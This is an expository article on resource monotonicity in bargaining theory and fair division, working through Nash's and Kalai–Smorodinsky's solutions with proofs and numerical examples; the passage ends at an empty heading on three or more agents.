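# Resource monotonicity in bargaining theory and fair division

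## Bargaining problems, division rules and two meanings of "more to share"

Resource monotonicity requires that a rule for sharing leave nobody worse off when there is more to share. It comes up in two neighbouring fields. Bargaining theory asks which agreement people will reach, or ought to reach, when they can all gain by agreeing but want different terms. Fair division asks how to split a stock of goods among people who have equal rights to it. In both fields, researchers propose axioms, which are properties a good rule should have, and work out which rules satisfy which axioms together. The best-known bargaining rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, and many rules for dividing goods fail resource monotonicity, even though it sounds like one of the milder axioms.

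"More to share" can mean more goods or more ways for people to be well off, and a rule may behave well under one kind of growth and badly under the other.

### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described a negotiation by a feasible set S and a disagreement point d. The set S contains every combination of utilities that the agents can reach by agreeing, where utility is a number that measures how much an agent likes an outcome. The point d lists the utilities they get if they fail to agree. The pair (S, d) is a bargaining problem. Reaching any point of S other than d requires everyone's consent, so any agent can bring about d by refusing.

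*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) gives the example of a couple choosing between the park and the cinema on a Sunday. Suppose the park is worth 3 to Anna and 1 to Ben, the cinema 1 to Anna and 3 to Ben, and a Sunday at home 0 to both. So far S has only three points, (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). But Anna and Ben can also agree to toss a coin. Each then has an even chance of 3 and of 1, which is worth 2, so (2, 2) is also in S. A biased coin gives them any other point on the straight line between (3, 1) and (1, 3). This is why economists take S to be convex, meaning that the line between any two points in S is also in S.

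Nash assumed that agents value a coin toss at the average utility of its outcomes. He borrowed this assumption from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that a utility function with this property exists if a person's preferences over lotteries meet certain consistency conditions. The conditions do not determine the function's zero point or unit, so if u represents Ben's preferences, 10u + 7 does too.

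Convexity matters because it gives the Nash solution a single answer. Without the coin, the park and the cinema would tie, because the Nash solution maximises the product of gains and 3 × 1 = 1 × 3. *Nonconvex bargaining problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys how theorists have handled such cases.

S is also comprehensive, which means that agents can throw utility away. If Ben can have 1 at the park, he can also have 0 there. Formally, if x is in S and y gives every agent something between his disagreement utility and his utility at x, then y is in S too. In the example, this makes S a five-sided area with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3). No agent prefers (3, 0) to (3, 1), but proofs often need points like (3, 0). A common step is to replace S with a small symmetric subset that has corners of this kind, which works only if those corners are in S.

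The remaining conditions are technical: S is closed and bounded, and it contains at least one agreement that is better than d for everyone.

### Rules and axioms

A rule, or solution, selects one point F(S, d) of S for every bargaining problem (S, d). Nash meant his rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers would do, while other economists treat a rule as advice to an arbitrator. The difference affects what counts as a good argument for an axiom, because a prediction has to fit how people bargain, whereas advice has to be fair or at least useful to the parties.

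Weak Pareto optimality excludes an agreement if another agreement is better for everyone, while strong Pareto optimality excludes it if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. In Anna and Ben's problem, the point (3, ½) satisfies only the weak condition. Anna cannot get more than 3, so no agreement is better for both of them, but (3, 1) is better for Ben and no worse for Anna.

Symmetry requires that the agents get equal utilities if S and d are unchanged when the agents swap places. Anna and Ben's problem is symmetric, so a symmetric rule that is also weakly Pareto optimal must select (2, 2).

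Scale invariance requires that the outcome not depend on the units or the zero point in which each agent's utility is measured. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on EU goods. The EU's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Symmetry and Pareto optimality give t = ½. If the EU's utility is instead written as 2(1 − t), its preferences are unchanged, so a scale-invariant rule keeps the tariff at ½. The egalitarian solution, which gives the agents equal gains, moves it to ⅔, because the EU's gain from any tariff cut appears twice as large on the new scale.

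Contraction independence is the controversial axiom. If a rule selects a point of a feasible set T, and T shrinks to a set S that still contains that point, the axiom requires the rule to select it again. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair when they have all of T to choose from should be willing to agree in advance not to pursue anything outside S. But suppose that Anna and Ben have settled on (2, 2), and then every agreement worth more than 2 to Ben drops out. Ben has lost all of his better options and Anna has lost none of hers, yet the axiom still requires (2, 2). Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that contractions like this one seem to favour one side and call for an adjustment. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) recounts the objection, along with some misgivings that Nash himself expressed in 1953. Because of the objection, Thomson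 avoids the axiom's usual name, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which implies that the lost options were irrelevant.

### Nash's theorem

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), among the points of S that are no worse than d for either agent. For Anna and Ben it is (2, 2), with a product of 4.

Nash proved that for two agents the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. It is easy to check that the solution satisfies all four, and the proof that no other rule does is short enough to give in full.

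Let (S, d) be any problem and F any rule that satisfies the four axioms. Because F is scale invariant, we can choose the zero point and unit of each agent's utility so that d becomes (0, 0) and the Nash solution becomes (1, 1). We then only need to show that F selects (1, 1).

Next, no point y in the rescaled S can have y₁ + y₂ > 2. If there were one, the agents could agree on a lottery that gives y with a small probability ε and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their utilities would be

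1 + ε(y₁ + y₂ − 2) + ε²(y₁ − 1)(y₂ − 1),

and for small enough ε this exceeds 1, since the ε² term shrinks much faster than the ε term. But 1 was the largest product available in S. So convexity puts the whole of S on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2.

Let T be a symmetric set that contains S and has that line as its upper edge. By symmetry, F selects a point of T at which both utilities are equal, and by weak Pareto optimality that point must be (1, 1). Since S is a subset of T that contains (1, 1), contraction independence implies that F also selects (1, 1) in S.

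That last step depends heavily on contraction independence. T is an imaginary problem, much larger than the real problem S, and shares with it only the slope of the boundary at a single point. How far S extends elsewhere, and in whose favour, does not affect the Nash solution as long as that point still has the largest product.

Dropping any one axiom allows other rules. Without weak Pareto optimality, a rule could always select d. Without symmetry, Kıbrıs notes, the weighted Nash solutions qualify, which raise each gain to a power that represents the agent's bargaining strength. Without scale invariance, the egalitarian solution qualifies. Without contraction independence, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution qualifies, which gives every agent the same fraction of their own largest possible gain.

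The Nash solution is scale invariant, but it still depends on attitudes to risk. In the tariff example, suppose the candidate country becomes risk-averse, with utility √t instead of t. The Nash solution now maximises (1 − t)√t, and the tariff falls from ½ to ⅓. Scale invariance does not rule this out, because taking the square root makes a linear utility function concave, which no change of units can do.

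### From goods to utilities

In many applications, S is derived from goods. In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter small possessions without money. Bill starts with a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack with a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash gives each object a utility for each person and plots the gains from every possible swap. At the Nash solution, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill's utility rises from 12 to 24 and Jack's from 6 to 11, so the product of gains is 12 × 5 = 60.

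Fair division starts from a common stock instead of private possessions. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson 2007) sets out the standard model, which has several divisible goods, a stock Ω that specifies the amount of each, and a group of agents with preferences over bundles. An allocation gives each agent a bundle, and the bundles add up to Ω. A division rule selects an allocation for every combination of preferences and stock.

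To turn such an economy into a bargaining problem, we choose a utility function for each agent and record the utilities that each allocation produces. Those points make up S, together with lotteries over them if the set would not otherwise be convex. The natural disagreement point is the one where nobody gets anything, as in Chen and Maskin (1999), *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*.

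Reducing a problem to (S, d) discards some information. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) considers two people sharing four apples and four bananas. One person's utility is half the number of fruits he gets, and the other's is the square root of her apples times her bananas. If she gets k of each, the utilities are 4 − k and k, and no allocation gives a total above 4, so S is the triangle u₁ + u₂ ≤ 4. Two people who care only about money and have four dollars to share produce the same triangle. A rule that depends only on (S, d) must give the same utilities in both cases, a restriction economists call welfarism. It excludes even the rule of splitting all the goods in half, since half of the goods can be worth different amounts to different people in problems with identical feasible sets.

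If the stock grows to six apples and six bananas, the triangle becomes u₁ + u₂ ≤ 6, which contains the old one. Adding goods never removes a point from the feasible set, because the agents can still carry out any old allocation and leave the extra goods unused.

The converse fails. Suppose that Anna and Ben hear of a picnic worth 3 to Anna and 1.9 to Ben. Their feasible set now bulges outwards on one side, but the most that either of them can get is still 3. The ideal point, which lists each agent's highest utility in any agreement that leaves no one worse off than disagreement, is therefore still (3, 3). Extra goods cannot cause this kind of growth if agents always want more, because each agent would be better off with the whole of the larger stock than with the whole of the old one.

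A division economy allows fewer kinds of growth than bargaining theory in general, so a rule can be monotonic in the first setting but not in the second. According to a review of *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988), when two agents divide a single good, an increase in the stock never leaves either of them worse off under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. With two or more goods, it can.

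### Three monotonicity axioms

Economists have formalized the idea that growth should hurt nobody as three axioms, each with a different definition of growth. In the examples below, Anna and Ben start from (2, 2).

| Axiom | What grows | What the axiom requires | What it forbids, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | S, in any way, with d fixed | No agent's utility falls | A concert worth 6 to Anna and 1.5 to Ben becomes possible, and the rule selects it |
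| Individual monotonicity (two agents) | The most that one agent can get at each utility level of the other, with d and the other's ideal utility fixed | The first agent's utility does not fall | The picnic worth 3 to Anna and 1.9 to Ben becomes possible, and the rule selects it |
| Resource monotonicity | The stock of goods, with preferences fixed | No agent likes his new bundle less than his old one | Four more apples arrive, and one of the fruit-sharers ends up with a bundle he likes less |

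Strong monotonicity applies to every enlargement of S, while individual monotonicity applies only to some. Individual monotonicity does not apply to Ben's loss in the concert case, because the concert raises Anna's ideal utility from 3 to 6. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, introduced an axiom of this kind in place of contraction independence. The version in the table, which includes a condition on the other agent's ideal utility, follows *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*.

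A bargaining rule that satisfies strong monotonicity also satisfies resource monotonicity in a division economy, since more goods mean a larger S and the disagreement point stays the same. The converse is false. Equal division is resource monotonic, because half of a larger stock is never worse than half of a smaller one. But Chen and Maskin describe a case in which two agents share one unit of a good, and their utility functions change so that S expands while the second agent's utility from half a unit falls from ¾ to ½. Equal division therefore violates strong monotonicity, even though the amount of the good has not changed.

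One reason to want these axioms is fairness. Thomson derives resource monotonicity from an idea of solidarity: if circumstances change and nobody in particular is responsible, everyone's welfare should move in the same direction. This argument is weaker when somebody is responsible. If Anna had spent months organising the concert, it is not obvious that Ben should be guaranteed not to lose half a point because of it.

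The other reason is about incentives and does not depend on who deserves what. An agent who would lose from growth has a reason to prevent it. Chen and Maskin point out that if agents can damage one another's means of production, a rule may have to be monotonic to remove the temptation to do so. Thomson mentions a related problem in markets where people own their goods individually. Under competitive pricing, an owner can sometimes gain by destroying part of what he owns. Similarly, if Ben knows that the rule would select the concert, he is better off making sure that Anna never hears about it.

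## How the Nash solution can leave one side worse off when options grow

Ben is right to fear the concert if he and Anna use the Nash solution. With the concert available, the lottery that maximizes the product of their utilities sends them to the concert with probability 0.9 and to the cinema with probability 0.1. Anna's utility rises from 2 to 5.5, and Ben's falls from 2 to 1.65. The concert also doubles Anna's ideal utility, but an agent can lose under the Nash solution even when the other side's ideal utility does not change.

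### An agent who loses although he could get more

Let the disagreement point be (0, 0). The feasible set S has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (¾, ¾) and (1, 0), and T has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0).

T contains S. Three of the corners of S are also corners of T, so we only need to check the fourth, (¾, ¾). The upper edge of T is the line y = 1 − 0.3x, where x is agent 1's utility and y is agent 2's. At x = ¾, this gives y = 0.775, so (¾, ¾) lies just inside T. Since T is convex and contains every corner of S, it contains all of S.

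The frontier of S, its upper edge, has two straight parts. From (0, 1) to (¾, ¾) it is y = 1 − x/3, and the product xy = x − x²/3 increases throughout. From (¾, ¾) to (1, 0) it is y = 3 − 3x, and the product 3x − 3x² decreases throughout, because it peaks at x = ½, before this part begins. The Nash solution of S is therefore (¾, ¾), with a product of 0.5625.

In T the product is x − 0.3x², which would keep rising until x = 1⅔. Agent 1 cannot get more than 1, so the Nash solution of T is (1, 0.7), with a product of 0.7. Agent 2's utility has dropped from 0.75 to 0.7, even though he could get more in T than in S at every level of agent 1's utility above zero:

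| Agent 1's utility | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most that agent 2 can get in S | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Most that agent 2 can get in T | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.73 | 0.7 |

*NashのBargaining問題とその複占への応用*, a Japanese article by 是枝 about bargaining between two firms, credits the example to Kalai and Smorodinsky. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* also credits them with the general observation that an agent can lose when the most he can get rises for every level of the other agent's utility. Kalai and Kalai (2011), co-written by Ehud Kalai, described his 1975 paper with Smorodinsky as a criticism of Nash's solution for lacking monotonicity.

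Both agents' ideal utilities are 1 in S and in T, so the example shows that the Nash solution violates individual monotonicity. The solution also violates restricted monotonicity, a weaker axiom that applies only to expansions that leave both agents' ideal utilities unchanged. Kıbrıs attributes this axiom to Alvin Roth.

### Why a cheaper concession can hurt the agent who makes it

Write the frontier as y = f(x). The Nash solution maximises x f(x), so if the frontier is smooth at the solution, the derivative of this product is zero there:

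f(x) + x f′(x) = 0, or equivalently −f′(x) = f(x)/x.

Here −f′(x) is the rate at which agent 2 loses utility as agent 1 gains it. At the Nash solution this rate equals the ratio of agent 2's utility to agent 1's, so raising agent 1's utility by 1% lowers agent 2's by 1%. If agent 2's utility fell by less than 1%, moving the agreement further in agent 1's favor would increase the product of their utilities.

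In S, moving past (¾, ¾) lowers agent 2's payoff by about 3% for every 1% that agent 1 gains, so the Nash solution stops there. In T, at the nearby point (¾, 0.775), the same 1% gain lowers his payoff by only about 0.3%. The product of their payoffs therefore keeps growing as the agreement moves in agent 1's favour, until she reaches her maximum of 1. T is larger than S, but its frontier is also flatter, and here that hurts agent 2 more than the extra room helps him.

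The same effect occurs in Anna and Ben's problem. Suppose the park opens a café that Ben likes and Anna does not care about. The park is now worth v to Ben instead of 1, but it is still worth 3 to Anna. The cinema is still worth 1 to Anna and 3 to Ben.

| Worth of the park to Ben (v) | Chance that they go to the park | Anna's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 69% | 2.375 | 1.9 |
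| 1.8 | 100% | 3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 100% | 3 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 100% | 3 | 2.5 |

Ben's utility falls as the café gets better, until v reaches 1.8 and they go to the park for certain. It then rises, but returns to 2 only when the park is worth 2 to him. Going to the park instead of the cinema lowers Ben's utility by 2 without the café, but by only 1.6 when v = 1.4. Anna still gains 2, so the Nash product is largest at a lottery that favours the park more. If Ben has a say in whether the café opens, he should oppose it unless it makes the park worth more than 2 to him.

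A short calculation shows which expansions have this effect. Suppose the frontier is straight around the Nash solution, and choose units of utility so that it is y = c − x there. Each agent then gets c/2. Now raise the frontier by a small amount h(x), which can differ from place to place. The new solution maximises x(c − x + h(x)), so

c − 2x + h + x h′ = 0.

Solving for x, and then substituting into y = c − x + h, gives

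x = c/2 + ½(h + x h′)

y = c/2 + ½(h − x h′),

where h and its slope h′ take their values at the new agreement. Agent 2's utility changes by half of h − x h′, so he loses whenever x h′ exceeds h. Agent 1 loses in the mirror-image case, when h falls so steeply that h + x h′ is negative.

If h is the same everywhere, the agents split it equally. If h is proportional to agent 1's utility, she gets all of it and agent 2's utility doesn't change. Agent 2 loses if h grows by more than 1% for each 1% increase in agent 1's utility. Such expansions add little or nothing to the agreements that are good for agent 2, and increasingly more to those that are good for agent 1. The café adds nothing at the cinema, where x = 1, and v − 1 at the park, where x = 3. So h = k(x − 1), with k = (v − 1)/2, and h − x h′ = −k. Ben therefore loses k/2, which is 0.1 when v = 1.4, as in the table.

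No expansion can hurt either agent if the old frontier is a straight line from one axis to the other, so that S is a triangle. Because the old frontier is straight and the new feasible set must be convex, h cannot curve upwards. The tangent to h at x, extended back to zero, therefore reaches a height of h − x h′ that is no lower than h(0). Since the expansion removes nothing, h(0) is at least zero, and so is h − x h′. Anna and Ben's frontier, by contrast, bends at the cinema. The cinema already gives Ben the most he can get, and the café raises the frontier only on Anna's side of the bend.

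### How much an agent can lose

The Nash solution limits the harm. When S grows to T and the disagreement point stays fixed, the old agreement is still available, so the largest product of gains in T is at least as large as in S. If every agent's gain shrank, the product would shrink too, so at least one agent does not lose. If one agent does lose, someone else must gain enough to keep the product from falling. In the example of S and T, agent 2 keeps 93% of his utility, agent 1 gets 133% of hers, and the product grows by 24%.

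With two agents, neither can lose more than half of his gain over disagreement when the feasible set grows. Nash's proof shows that S lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 once the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the solution is (1, 1), so neither agent can get more than 2 unless the other does worse than in disagreement. The Nash solution therefore always gives each agent at least half of his ideal gain, a property called midpoint domination. Rachmilevitch credits Joel Sobel with proving this in 1981. An agent's ideal gain cannot fall when the feasible set grows, so after any expansion he still has at least half of the most he could have had before.

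A loss can come very close to that limit. Let S be the square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), where the agents agree on (1, 1). Adding an option worth 100 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2 changes the Nash solution to a nearly even lottery between (1, 1) and the new option. Agent 1's expected utility rises from 1 to 50, while agent 2's falls from 1 to about 0.505.

When options are added, the Nash solution guarantees only that at least one agent does not lose, so more agents can lose as the number of agents grows. Suppose three agents can each have any utility between 0 and 1, whatever the others get. The Nash solution is (1, 1, 1). Now add the option (10, 0.9, 0.9), which has a product of 8.1. No lottery between the two has a higher product, because giving (1, 1, 1) a small probability ε would reduce agent 1's utility by a fraction 0.9ε and raise each of the others' by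 only about 0.11ε. The Nash solution therefore moves to (10, 0.9, 0.9), and agents 2 and 3 are worse off.

Agent 1's gain need not be that large. By the same calculation, the Nash solution would also select (1.3, 0.9, 0.9), where agent 1 gains three tenths and the others each lose a tenth. With more agents, a similar option can leave all but one of them worse off, although each may lose only a little.

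### The dispute over contraction independence

In S the two agents are in symmetric positions, so symmetry and weak Pareto optimality are enough to select (¾, ¾). The dispute is about T, where Nash's argument for (1, 0.7) relies on contraction independence. Following his proof, we put T inside a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1.4). A change of units makes the triangle symmetric, so the agents should agree on the midpoint of its long edge, which is (1, 0.7). Cutting the triangle down to T halves the most that agent 1 can get, from 2 to 1, and reduces the most that agent 2 can get by less than a third, from 1.4 to 1, but contraction independence keeps the agreement at (1, 0.7).

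Luce and Raiffa set out the objection to lopsided contractions like this one but rejected it. They compared two games in which the Nash solution gives 5 dollars to the first player and 50 to the second, though the second player could hope for far more in one game than in the other. They wrote that critics of the axiom think a fair solution should reflect what the players can aspire to, so the second player should get less in the game where his prospects are poorer. Luce and Raiffa replied that, given the disagreement point, some of these aspirations are empty dreams. They also hinted that they had changed their minds about this before.

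Their reply is convincing for the far ends of the frontier. Agent 1 was never going to get (2, 0), because agent 2 gains nothing from it and can refuse, so it is not clear why she should be compensated when that option disappears. The reply is less convincing for the example of S and T. There, agent 2 could now have 0.775 instead of 0.75 while agent 1 keeps her old utility of ¾, so he can reasonably ask why he should end up with 0.7.

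Defenders of the Nash solution can answer by asking which agent would concede. In 1930 the economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the bargainer who would lose the smaller fraction of his utility by accepting the other's demand should concede. Suppose that in T agent 1 demands (1, 0.7) and agent 2 demands (¾, 0.775). Agent 1 would lose 25% by conceding and agent 2 less than 10%, so agent 2 concedes. Now suppose that in S agent 1 demands (0.8, 0.6) and agent 2 demands (¾, ¾). Agent 1 would lose about 6% by conceding and agent 2 would lose 20%, so agent 1 concedes. On this account, the expansion hurts agent 2 because it makes holding out less worthwhile for him. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1956 that Zeuthen's principle leads to the Nash solution in general, since the player who concedes is always the one whose demand has the smaller product of utilities.

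*Bargaining and Justice* (1985), a paper on what rational bargaining implies for principles of justice, argues against both contraction independence and Zeuthen's model of how people bargain.

But there is other support for the Nash solution that does not start from the axiom. Kıbrıs describes a result that Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky published in 1986, about a game in which two players take turns to make offers until one accepts. Suppose that both players value an agreement one round later at a fraction δ of its utility now. Let agent 1 always propose the point (x₁, x₂) on the frontier, and agent 2 always propose (z₁, z₂). In equilibrium, each proposer offers just enough to make the other willing to accept now instead of waiting a round to make his own offer, so

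x₂ = δz₂ and z₁ = δx₁.

It follows that x₁x₂ = δx₁z₂ = z₁z₂, so the two proposals have the same product of utilities. As the players become more patient and δ approaches 1, the proposals get closer together. Two points on the frontier with equal products lie on either side of the point where the product is largest, so both proposals converge on the Nash solution. Options far from the proposals do not affect the calculation. Contraction independence therefore follows from how the players bargain, whether or not anyone considers it fair.

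Nash offered a game of this sort in 1953. Each player demands a utility, and if the demands are incompatible, there is some probability that the talks break down and both get their disagreement utilities. As that probability approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. Kıbrıs also describes a game by Eric van Damme in which each player names a bargaining rule. If the two rules lead to different agreements, the feasible set shrinks so that neither player can get more than his own rule gave him, and the players apply both rules again to the smaller set. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to name the Nash solution.

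These games are good evidence for the Nash solution as a prediction, at least where people bargain roughly as the games describe. They support it much less as advice to an arbitrator. If agent 2 gets 0.7 because he is in a weak position to hold out, an arbitrator has no obvious reason to copy that result, and may have been brought in to avoid it.

An arbitrator could weaken contraction independence instead of dropping it, but the resulting rule may still be close to Nash's. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, studied rules that can select several agreements at once, on feasible sets that need not be convex. He found that a weak version of the axiom, together with standard ones, still leads to rules based on weighted products of the agents' normalised utilities.

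An arbitrator cannot keep all of Nash's axioms and add individual monotonicity. Rachmilevitch explains that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies individual monotonicity, weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. Anyone who accepts the last three axioms and thinks that agent 2 should not lose when S grows to T has to give up contraction independence.

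## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and individual monotonicity

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every agent the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Roth (1979), in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, traces it to a 1953 paper by Howard Raiffa, who meant it for arbitrators. Kalai and Smorodinsky supplied the axioms in 1975. Under this rule the café cannot make Ben worse off, but the rule imposes losses that the Nash solution does not. With three or more agents, it can also choose an outcome where some agents could gain without anyone else losing.

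### The axiom

For a problem (S, d), let a₁ and a₂ be the agents' ideal utilities, and let g₂(x₁) be the most that agent 2 can get when agent 1 gets x₁. Now let S grow to T while d stays fixed. Individual monotonicity requires that F₂(T, d) ≥ F₂(S, d) whenever

- a₁ is the same in T as in S, and
- g₂(x₁) is at least as large in T as in S for every x₁ from d₁ up to a₁.

The axiom makes the same demand for agent 1 with the roles swapped.

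Because agents can discard utility, the second condition means that T contains every agreement in S that is no worse than d for either agent. The axiom therefore requires that agent 2 not lose from any expansion that leaves agent 1's ideal utility unchanged, whether or not agent 2's own ideal utility rises. It does not require that agent 2 gain.

The first condition is needed because the most an agent could get may affect what she can fairly ask for. If agent 1's maximum is 1 both before and after the expansion, she has no new reason to demand a larger share at agent 2's expense. If her maximum has doubled, she may have a reason, and the axiom leaves that case open. Without the first condition, the axiom would cover every expansion and become strong monotonicity, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates.

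### Finding the solution

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the last point of S on the straight line from d to the ideal point. Each point on this line gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

In the example of S and T from the previous section, both ideal utilities are 1 and d is (0, 0), so the line is y = x. It leaves S at (¾, ¾). The upper edge of T is y = 1 − 0.3x, so the line leaves T where x = 1 − 0.3x, at (10/13, 10/13). Both agents' utilities rise from 0.75 to about 0.77, whereas the Nash solution lowered agent 2's utility to 0.7.

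Anna and Ben's ideal utilities are both 3, with or without the café, so here too the rule gives them equal utilities:

| Worth of the park to Ben | Ben's utility, Nash solution | Ben's utility, Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.11 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Ben now gains from every improvement to the café, but this leaves Anna with less. When the park is worth 2.5 to Ben, they always go there under the Nash solution, and Anna gets 3. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they go to the cinema one time in five, and she gets 2.6 on average.

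Multiplying an agent's utility by ten also multiplies his ideal gain by ten and leaves the fraction of it he receives unchanged, so the rule is scale invariant. Like the Nash solution, it depends on attitudes to risk. In the tariff example, a candidate country with utility √t and an EU with utility 1 − t both have an ideal utility of 1, so the rule sets √t = 1 − t, which Kıbrıs solves as a tariff of 0.38. That is better for the candidate than the Nash tariff of ⅓ but worse than the ½ it would get if it were risk-neutral.

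The rule also gives each agent at least half of his ideal gain. The agents can always toss a fair coin between agent 1's best agreement and agent 2's best, which gives each of them at least half in expectation, so the last feasible point on the line must also give each at least half.

### Why no other rule will do

For two agents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity.

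We first check that the solution satisfies the axioms. No agreement is better for both agents than the last point on the line, because they could otherwise throw away a little utility and reach a point further along it. Symmetry is immediate, and the argument about fractions covers scale invariance. For individual monotonicity, let d be (0, 0) and suppose that S grows to T, with a₂ unchanged and a₁ the same or higher. The line to the ideal point keeps its slope or gets flatter, so it passes through the old solution (x₁, x₂) or directly beneath it. The point on the new line that gives agent 1 x₁ gives agent 2 at most x₂, so it belongs to T. The new solution is at that point or further out, so agent 1 gets at least x₁.

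The second step is to show that no other rule satisfies all four. Let F be any rule that satisfies them, and let (S, d) be any problem. Scale invariance lets us choose units and zero points so that d is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of S is then a point (t, t), with t between ½ and 1.

Let R be the set with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (t, t) and (1, 0). All four corners are in S. It contains (0, 1) because some agreement gives agent 2 a utility of 1, and agent 1 can throw away her own utility from that agreement. It contains (1, 0) by the same argument with the agents swapped. Since S is convex, it contains all of R. R is symmetric, and (t, t) is its only weakly Pareto optimal point with equal utilities, so F selects (t, t) in R.

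Now let R grow to S. Both agents' ideal utilities are 1 in R and in S, so individual monotonicity, applied to each agent, guarantees both at least t in S.

It remains to show that neither agent gets more than t. If t = 1, neither can. If t < 1, suppose S contained a point (t, t + ε) with ε > 0. The agents could then mix it with a small probability of (1, 0), which would give both more than t. By discarding any difference between their utilities, they could reach a point on the line beyond (t, t), but (t, t) is the last point of S on that line. So F must select (t, t).

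The proof applies the axiom only to an expansion that changes neither agent's ideal utility, so restricted monotonicity is enough, as Roth points out.

This proof starts from a smaller problem inside the original one and expands it, whereas Nash's proof starts from a larger problem and cuts it down. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends only on the ideal point and on where the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point meets the frontier.

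The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can therefore fail to respond to improvements that look relevant. Take S from the earlier example, with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (¾, ¾) and (1, 0), and add the agreement (0.6, 1). Before, agent 2 could get his ideal utility of 1 only if agent 1 got nothing, but now he can get it while she gets 0.6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (¾, ¾), because the ideal point and the crossing point have not moved. The Nash solution moves to (0.6, 1), which reduces agent 1's utility by a fifth. An arbitrator might reasonably think that agent 2 deserves some gain from the new option, but less than the Nash solution gives him.

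### Losses that the axiom allows

Let S be the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Both rules select (1, 1). Add the agreement (2, 0), so that the upper edge runs from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and then down to (2, 0). Agent 1's ideal utility rises to 2, so the line from (0, 0) to the ideal point becomes y = x/2. It meets the sloping edge, y = 2 − x, at the new Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (4/3, 2/3), so agent 2 loses a third of his utility.

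Individual monotonicity does not forbid this, because agent 1's ideal utility changed. The Nash solution stays at (1, 1): on the sloping edge the product x(2 − x) falls as soon as x exceeds 1. With a better new option for agent 1, the Nash solution hurts agent 2 as well, but always less:

| New option | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.33, 0.67) |
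| (3, 0) | (1.5, 0.75) | (1.8, 0.6) |
| (10, 0) | (5, 0.56) | (5.26, 0.53) |
| (100, 0) | (50, 0.505) | (50.25, 0.503) |

Luce and Raiffa would presumably have called (2, 0) another empty dream, for which agent 1 should get no credit. A defender of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can reply that the agents do use this option, since they reach (4/3, 2/3) by a lottery with a one-in-three chance of (2, 0). Agent 1 could add that the lottery lets her gain exactly as much as agent 2 gives up. This reply works only if their units of utility are comparable, and scale invariance rules out such comparisons.

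The rule also creates awkward incentives, since agent 1 gains from finding an agreement that is very good for her and worthless to agent 2, while agent 2 gains from suppressing it. However, raising one agent's ideal utility does not always harm the other. With the concert available, the line from (0, 0) to the ideal point (6, 3) meets the new frontier at (4.125, 2.0625), so Ben, who lost under the Nash solution, gains slightly.

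The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution computes the ideal point only from agreements that neither agent would veto. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* describes a variant, the Kalai–Rosenthal solution, that uses every point in the feasible set. Suppose the option added to the square is (3, −1) instead of (2, 0). The agreements that neither agent would veto are the same as before, since the edge from (1, 1) to (3, −1) passes through (2, 0), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is still (4/3, 2/3). The variant takes agent 1's maximum payoff to be 3 and selects (1.5, 0.5). Agent 2 gets 0.5 instead of 2/3 because of an agreement that he would refuse.

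Rachmilevitch uses the same enlarged square to show that an agent whose options grow can gain more under the Nash solution than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Let the set with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0) expand to the full rectangle in which agent 1 can have 2 while agent 2 has 1. Both solutions now select (2, 1). Agent 1 gains 1 under the Nash solution but only 2/3 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which had already given her 4/3 because her maximum payoff in the original set was 2.

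### Three or more agents

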